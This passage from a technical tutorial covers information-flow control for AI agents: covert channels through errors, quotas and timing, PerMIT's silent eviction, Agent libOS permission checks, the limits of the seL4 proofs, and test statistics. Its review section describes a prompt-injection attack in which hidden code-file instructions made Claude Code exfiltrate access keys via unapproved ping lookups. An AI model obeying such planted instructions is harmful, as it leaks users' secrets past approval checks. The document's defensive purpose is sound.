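This does not help if `f` never returns, because the caller then never reaches its next line. LIO's `toLabeled` operation has this weakness. It runs a block that may read secrets, then restores the program's earlier label when the block ends. If the block loops forever for some secrets, whether the program continues reveals information about them. LIO-PAR omits the operation because of this termination channel. *Language-Based Agent Control* (2026) uses `toLabeled` to let a subagent read untrusted data and write a message without exposing the main agent to that data. A developer who used the same pattern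 to protect contracts would introduce this leak.

The host can instead run `f` in a separate process, with its own share of time and memory, and immediately return an empty wrapper so the public code can continue. When the process finishes or reaches a limit, the host puts the result or the error in the wrapper. If later public code has to wait for the secret part, the host can resume that code at a fixed deadline, whatever happened in the secret part.

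Returning the same error for every refusal hides less than wrapping does. If `contracts.read` can return "no such file", "not permitted" or "over budget", each message reveals something different. Replacing all three with "not available" hides the reason, but the caller can still detect that the call failed. To hide that too, the host has to return the same message after a success.

### Silent eviction in PerMIT

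In *PerMIT*, Jiang, Bai and colleagues (2026) built a memory system for agents that gives the same reply whether a request succeeds or fails. It protects integrity rather than secrets: untrusted stored text, such as web pages, must not influence the main agent unless a person or a checking model approves it. This problem has the same structure as a leak, with the attacker's text in place of the secret and the main agent in place of the observer.

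The agent never sees untrusted text before approval. When it searches the untrusted store, it gets an opaque handle, a reference it can pass on but not open. It gets the same handle whether the search finds something, finds nothing, crashes or runs out of budget. The handle's number depends only on the agent's own earlier operations, so it does not reveal how many items the store contains. Tool calls return a fixed acknowledgement, even when the tool reports an error.

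A "store full" error could undermine these protections, because an attacker who controls a tool's output can decide how many items the tool adds and so use the error to signal the agent. PerMIT's formal model avoids this problem by assuming unlimited storage. For real systems, Jiang and colleagues add the rule that if the untrusted store has a quota, the host must silently delete items from that store to make room and never return an error the agent can see.

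Silent deletion works here because the agent cannot see which untrusted items exist. If two tasks could read a shared store directly, one could send the other a bit by pushing out an item, because the other could see that it was missing. To prevent this, the host would need to give each task a separate store or hide missing items as PerMIT does.

Jiang and colleagues proved that if two runs have the same user input, the same content on the approval screen and the same approval decisions, the agent behaves identically in both, whatever the untrusted store contains. They checked the core proof in Lean. The proof does not cover timing or termination, so a search that takes longer when the store is full could still act as a signal.

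### What silence costs

An agent that receives the same reply whether it succeeds or fails cannot easily correct its mistakes. In PerMIT, an agent may pass an empty handle to a tool. The user then sees a notice that there is no value, but the agent gets the same rejection it would get if the user had refused. It cannot tell whether to search again or ask the user for permission, so it may repeat resource-intensive work or give up too soon.

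Developers still need to know what happened. PerMIT records the real outcome of a deletion in an audit log that the agent does not see. A host that protects secrets can also keep such a log, but it has to restrict access to people entitled to see all the data that affected the log. A developer without that access may have to reproduce the failure with invented contracts.

Silent deletion also weakens availability, because an attacker who floods the store can push out useful notes and the agent gets no warning. The host should therefore alert an operator through a channel the agent cannot read. PerMIT also loses some availability when an agent sends a tool many stored items at once. If the user rejects one item, the whole batch fails, because telling the agent which part failed could reveal how many items there were.

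*APPA* (2026) instead makes refusals detailed. Suppose an agent has to file a public report, but reading a customer ticket would limit it to sending information to internal recipients. The refusal lists every route the policy still allows, such as accepting the limit or using an approved tool to remove private details from the ticket. The agent or a person then chooses one, or none.

A detailed error message is safe if the decision it explains depends only on facts the agent may already know, such as the tool's name and a public policy. It can leak information if the decision depends on something confidential, such as the number of people allowed to read a particular contract. A host can therefore explain errors in public data and in the code's syntax fully, and give uniform replies for decisions that depend on secrets.

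### Checking each new limit

Before adding a limit, the designer should work out three things:

1. **Who can cause it to trigger?** Include every task that can bring the limit closer, even indirectly through a host function or the garbage collector.
2. **Who can see that it triggered?** Include anyone who can see an error, a delay, a missing result, a log entry or the remaining balance.
3. **Whose budget pays?** Anyone who can see that budget may learn how much the task used, as with Lampson's bill.

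Let a be the label of the data a task in the first group has read, and b the label of what someone in the second group may see. The limit is safe if a ⊑ b for every such pair, meaning the task's data may flow to that observer. The same test applies to anyone who can see the budget, unless the host deducts a fixed amount regardless of use.

| Limit | Who can trigger it | Who can see that it triggered | Whose budget pays | What to change |
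|---|---|---|---|---|
| 800 MB shared by a fetcher and a reader that run together | Both | Both, and the site's operator through the fetcher | The parent's | Give each a fixed share |
| The reader's own 600 MB | The reader | The user, when the report fails | The reader's | Nothing, if the user may see all the contracts |
| One daily token limit for the whole account | Every user's tasks | Every user's tasks | The account's | Give each user a fixed share |
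| A quota on stored web pages | Anyone who controls a tool's output | The agent, if it gets an error | The store's | Delete old pages silently, and hide which ones are missing |

Outside companies set some limits, and the host cannot split these directly. For example, a model provider may allow an account 100,000 tokens per minute. The host can give secret tasks 60,000 and public tasks 40,000, and enforce both limits itself before sending requests. As long as the host counts tokens as the provider does, the account never exceeds the provider's limit, and a secret task cannot make a public one fail by using up the account's tokens.

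## Writing the specification and checking it

Under the split quota, a call such as `summarise(text)` must fit within the reader's share of the provider's limit. It also needs a capability, a label that lets the provider see the text, and money in the budget. A specification must define which rules apply to each call and what happens when a call does not meet one. Agent libOS, Zhang's runtime for agents, combines its rules in two formulas, one for operations and one for data leaving the system.

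### The operation check in Agent libOS

Let p be a running agent process and r a request that it makes. The host may carry out the request only if this is true:

OpAdmit(p, r) = live(p) ∧ cap(Cₚ, r) ∧ ceiling(Mₚ, r) ∧ policyOrHuman(p, r) ∧ budget(p, r) ∧ primitive(r).

The symbol ∧ means "and". Cₚ is the set of capabilities that p holds, and Mₚ is the host's description of what p's current task allows. In the contract task, each condition can block a request that the other five would allow:

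| Condition | What it requires | A request that it blocks |
|---|---|---|
| live | The process is still active | A command left over from a stopped reader tries to write the report |
| cap | The process holds a capability for this operation on this resource | The fetcher asks for a contract |
| ceiling | The current task allows this kind of effect | The agent tries to send an email with a capability left from an earlier job |
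| policyOrHuman | A fixed rule or a person allows the call | The reader tries to replace last week's report before the user has agreed |
| budget | The call fits the limits of the process and of every process above it | The reader makes a 41st model call when the limit is 40 |
| primitive | A typed operation identifies the actual resource and checks it | The reader opens `lease.txt`, which is a link to a file outside the folder |

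An action is allowed only if it passes every check. If a user's approval could replace a missing capability, one careless click on a misleading prompt could give the fetcher a contract.

In Agent libOS, a capability is a record containing a resource, a list of rights and sometimes an expiry date, which the host looks up. An object-capability runtime doesn't need this lookup, but the host still has to enforce the other five conditions.

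The last condition matters most for tools with many options. Git's options and settings can select a program to run or a server to contact. Agent libOS therefore offers a fixed list of Git operations instead of accepting arbitrary Git commands.

Zheng, Zhang and Mao (2026), in *LLM Agent Capabilities Should Follow Task Intent and Context Source*, tested a related kind of substitution. Their checker, IntentCap, accepts each part of a permission from only one kind of source. For example, a destination must come from the user, not from a document. When they merged the four kinds of source into one trusted pool, the checker accepted 3,593 (94%) of the 3,823 events it should have denied. The evaluation is preliminary and does not measure how often complete attacks succeed.

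### The flow check

The operation check does not ask where the data in a request came from. If a request sends data x to a destination s, Agent libOS also requires

The flow rule is FlowAdmit(p, r, x, s) = (sources(x) = V) ∧ (labels(V) = ℓ) ∧ (clear(s, ℓ) ∨ consume(release(p, x, s, V, ℓ))) ∧ (integrity(ℓ) ⪰ minIntegrity(r)). Here V stands for the sources of x, and ℓ for the labels of those sources. The rule admits a flow only if it meets two conditions. First, either s is cleared for ℓ, or the check consumes a release issued for that p, x, s, V and ℓ. Second, the integrity of ℓ is at least the minimum set for r.

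The symbol ∨ means "or". The terms work as follows:

- **sources(x) = V**: V lists the exact versions of the files and other sources behind the data. The host determines this list, not the model.
- **labels(V) = ℓ**: ℓ is the join of those sources' labels.
- **clear(s, ℓ)**: the host's register of destinations allows s to receive data with that label.
- **consume(release(…))**: if s is not cleared, a person may release this data to it once, within a maximum sensitivity that the host sets. The call uses up the release.
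- **integrity(ℓ) ⪰ minIntegrity(r)**: the data is trustworthy enough for the operation. Neither a clearance nor a release can waive this condition.

Suppose a program holds both `contracts` and `site` and tries to look up the law that a lease cites. The request passes the operation check, but its address carries the lease's label, and the legal site is not cleared to receive data with that label. The user can release that one address. The release applies only to this process, address, destination and version of the lease, so it becomes invalid if the code adds a word to the address. The lease keeps its label, and the next request needs a new release.

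Every request must pass the operation check, and every request that sends data out must also pass the flow check. The host repeats these checks immediately before it acts, because a file or a permission may have changed since the user approved the request.

Neither formula has a term for time. Two permitted requests pass both checks even if the delay between them reveals a clause. The formulas also do not determine what the code learns from a refusal. A complete specification therefore also needs rules for timing, output size and error messages.

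### Tests of Agent libOS

Zhang tested the runtime on 33 scripted tasks, then removed one protection at a time:

| Version | Tasks that passed the safety checks | Unauthorised effects |
|---|---|---|
| Simple wrapper around the tools | 13 of 33 | 20 of 29 |
| Full Agent libOS | 33 of 33 | 0 of 119 |
| Without approval for operations | 33 of 33 | 0 of 118 |
| Without separate namespaces | 31 of 33 | 2 of 121 |
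| Without narrower permissions for copied processes | 32 of 33 | 1 of 120 |

The full version also allowed all 119 effects that it should have allowed. Removing approval caused no unauthorised effects, so these tasks do not show that approval is necessary. No version removed the task ceiling, the budget or the flow check on its own. The case for keeping all the conditions therefore rests more on examples like those in the table of conditions than on this experiment.

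Zhang also ran a live model three times on each of four kinds of task. One kind required the agent to issue a single partial refund through a customer website, ignore a planted instruction and take account of a new request after a restart. All 12 runs were safe and completed their tasks.

Agent libOS is not an operating-system sandbox. It does not prevent hostile text from changing an agent's plan, and it cannot undo outside effects. Zhang does not claim noninterference. The runtime's token counts do not measure the provider's bill, so a host would need a separate limit in dollars. In one known exception to the order of checks, the runtime performs a read-only inspection of a Git repository before the normal authorisation, then repeats it as part of the authorised operation.

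### A specification for the contract task

This specification uses the split design, in which the fetcher finishes before the reader starts. It also includes the outside property manager, who may not read the contracts but receives the form that the reader can fill in 5,120 ways.

**Permitted resources**

| Program | What it may use |
|---|---|
| Fetcher | Up to three of 32 fixed pages on the legal site, and a folder in which to save them |
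| Reader | The contracts and saved pages (read only), `summarise`, a draft of the report, and the manager's form |

The host gets the fetcher's code from a new conversation that has never contained contract text. The user chooses the manager's address, and neither program can change it.

**Permitted flows and observers**

| Observer | What the observer may learn in one run | Assumed clock |
|---|---|---|
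| User | Everything in the contracts, the report and the form | Any |
| Model provider | Everything in the prompts, including contract text | Any |
| Site's operator | Nothing about the contracts, and up to 15.0 bits about the user's request | Exact, with the start time known |
| Property manager | Up to 12.3 bits about the contracts | Exact, with the start time known |
| Other users' tasks | Nothing | Exact |

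The operator's 15.0 bits come from the choice and order of the pages. The host sends the requests together, 30 seconds after the run starts, so their timing adds no information. The host runs the job on a dedicated machine and gives it a fixed share of the provider's quota to prevent leaks to other users' tasks. The specification assumes that the provider does not pass on what it receives.

The host sends the manager's form exactly ten minutes after the run starts. If the reader has failed, the host sends a standard form marked "no result". That makes 5,121 possible outcomes, or 12.3 bits.

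One form can raise an attacker's chance of guessing a random nine-digit price from one in a billion to about one in 195,000, and a second form could raise it to one in 38. The specification therefore allows only one form for each set of contracts, even if the user runs the task again. A single form can still reveal any one yes-or-no fact.

**Resource ceilings**

| Resource | Fetcher | Reader | What happens at the limit |
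|---|---|---|---|
| Processor time | 3 s | 15 s | The host kills all the program's processes and ends the run |
| Memory | 200 MB | 600 MB | The same |
| Elapsed time | 1 minute | 8 minutes | The same |
| Disk space | 20 MB | 25 MB | The host refuses the write |
| Page requests | 3 | None | The host refuses the request |
| Model calls | None | 40 calls, $1.02 in total | The host refuses the call, and the reader may finish without it |

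The processor, memory and disk limits follow the earlier budget, in which the parent process keeps a reserve for cleaning up. The spending limit allows 6,000 input tokens and 500 output tokens per call. At $3 and $15 per million tokens, 40 calls cost at most

40 × ($0.018 + $0.0075) = $1.02.

If a run ends early, the host keeps the old report and tells the user which limit stopped it. The manager sees only the standard form, so the reason for the failure does not leak.

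The specification does not promise that the report or the form is accurate, since a hostile page or contract could distort either.

### What the seL4 proof leaves out

A proof covers every possible run of a model, but the real system may do things the model does not describe. The information-flow proof for the seL4 kernel shows how a proof can leave out a channel as a result. In *seL4: From General Purpose to a Proof of Information Flow Enforcement* (2013), Murray, Matichuk and colleagues divided programs into partitions and set a policy for which partitions may send information to which others.

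Take two states of the system, s and t, and a partition p. Suppose the states match in the scheduler's data and in everything that the policy allows to influence p over the next n steps. Let s′ and t′ be states that the system can reach from s and t after those steps. The theorem is that

s′ ∼ₚ t′,

which means that everything p can read is the same in both. The result applies to all 8,830 lines of the kernel's C code, provided that the system meets several conditions. For instance, only the timer may interrupt a program, and no device may access memory directly.

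Work on the proof exposed a channel that even experienced seL4 developers had not considered. The kernel deletes an object when the last capability to it disappears, so a partition that deletes its own capability might detect whether another partition still has one. The researchers closed this channel by requiring a spare copy of each such capability to be kept where no partition can reach it.

The model has no explicit measure of time. One step covers everything a partition does between two ticks of the timer. The model records what is in memory at the end of the step, but not how long each memory access took. Two runs can therefore be identical in the model even if one was slower because another partition had filled the cache.

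In *The Last Mile*, Cock, Ge and colleagues (2014) measured this channel on the verified kernel. On one Arm processor, it carried 2,400 bits per second. Dividing the larger cache between partitions and clearing the smaller one at each switch reduced the rate to 25 bits per second, still enough to send a 1,024-bit key in about 41 seconds. They also found a new channel through the processor's instruction counter, which carried 1,100 bits per second. These measurements are consistent with the theorem, which does not cover timing.

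The seL4 Foundation's *What the Proofs Assume* acknowledges this limit. The confidentiality proof assumes that the hardware model includes every relevant channel, but the page says, "We know this not to be the case." Time protection is meant to close this gap, which also exists in LIO-PAR's theorem.

A proof also applies only to certain versions and processors. The seL4 Foundation's *seL4 News* reports that the confidentiality proof now covers 64-bit Arm processors. Barry (2026) explains that this required new proof techniques because some registers can keep their contents when the kernel switches programs. Version 17.0.0 of seL4 fixed security problems in parts of the kernel that the proofs do not cover. Anthropic had reported some of these problems.

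### Type checks and runtime monitors

A type check covers every input a program might receive, but only the properties that the types express. *LACUNA* (2026) describes a system in which a model writes code to fill a gap in a larger program. According to the paper, ordinary types check the form of an action, while Scala's capture checking also checks which capabilities the action uses. For example, the compiler rejects code that returns a file reader from the block where its capability is valid, because the program could otherwise use the reader after that block ends.

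Part of a single permission may still need to be checked at run time. In TACIT, the compiler prevents code from keeping access to a folder after the permitted block ends, but the library checks at run time whether each path is inside the folder. A reviewer therefore has to examine the library as well as the types. Odersky and colleagues also list the compiler, the runtime and the local model among the parts a user must trust.

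A runtime monitor can enforce rules that depend on events, such as when a permission should end. *Lingering Authority* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) tests a monitor called PORTICO on coding tasks. In one example, PORTICO gives an agent access to a second source file that it needs for part of a change, then withdraws access when the tests pass. The monitor rejected all 10 attempts to reuse expired permissions, while a version that never withdrew them allowed all 10.

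That result depends on a correct task description, an accurate list of what each tool does, and a monitor that sees every call. PORTICO does not cover covert channels. In the contract task, a monitor can enforce the limit of three page requests, but its log is not enough to establish that the choice of pages was independent of a secret, because checking noninterference requires comparing two runs and the log records only one.

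### What a clean test shows

TACIT's developers found no leaks in 131 trials with each model when the secrets were in the wrapper. Suppose the trials were independent and each had the same chance p of a leak. The chance of seeing no leaks would be (1 − p)¹³¹. The highest rate consistent with this result at 95% confidence is the value of p for which that chance is 5%:

(1 − p)¹³¹ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/131) ≈ 2.3%.

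A leak rate of 2.3% would be dangerous if an attacker could keep trying, because 100 independent attempts would produce at least one leak about 90% of the time. Showing that the rate is below 1% would take 299 trials without a leak, and showing that it is below 0.1% would take 2,995.

The trials were not fully independent, because they used only 21 different attacks: 10 prompt injections, each repeated with 12 tasks, and 11 malicious requests. If each attack either always works or never does, repeating it with another task adds no information. In that case there are only 21 independent results, and the upper limit rises to 13.3%.

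Even that figure applies only to attacks drawn at random from the same population as the tested ones. An attacker who studies the system can choose a method that the test left out, such as timing, and the calculation puts no upper bound on how often that method would succeed.

The same calculation gives an upper limit of 22% for the failure rate in Agent libOS's 12 live runs. It does not apply to the 33 scripted tasks, because rerunning a fixed script would normally give the same result.

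Tests of timing channels can also give false alarms. Small samples from two identical distributions look slightly different, so a closed channel appears to carry information. Cock and colleagues measured 27 bits per second after dividing the cache. They calculated that sampling error alone could produce at most 15 bits per second, so the channel was real.

### Failures to look for in a review

A reviewer should first look for ways around the checks. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* describes an attack on Claude Code, which asked for approval before running many network commands but not `ping`. Hidden instructions in a code file told the agent to read access keys and use `ping` to send them out in a domain name lookup, the same route the AWS attack used.

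| Failure | A test in the contract task |
|---|---|
| A tool bypasses the checks | Try to send a harmless marker through every tool, and record network traffic from outside the sandbox |
| The host checks one object and uses another | Replace a contract with a link after the check but before the read |
| A permission lasts too long | Reuse the fetcher's page object after the fetcher exits |
| The wrong source chooses a value | Put another email address in a contract and see where the form goes |
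| A person cannot tell what they are approving | Check that the prompt shows the exact data and destination |
| A retry resets a limit | Crash the reader several times, then count the forms, model calls and dollars |
| The host assumes that a lost request failed | Cut the connection after a model call leaves, and check that the host neither resends the call nor releases the money |
| A limit or an error reveals a secret | Run the task with two leases that differ in one clause, and compare what each outside observer sees |
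| The evidence describes a different system | Compare the installed version, processor and settings with those in the proof or test |

The test with two leases follows the definition of noninterference most closely. The manager's form is allowed to differ between the runs, but the requests to the legal site should not depend on the lease. Because a model's answers vary, the reviewer has to run each version many times and compare how often each result occurs. If the site's traffic differs by more than chance would explain, the specification has failed. Otherwise, the test has found no leak for that clause, but another clause could still trigger one.
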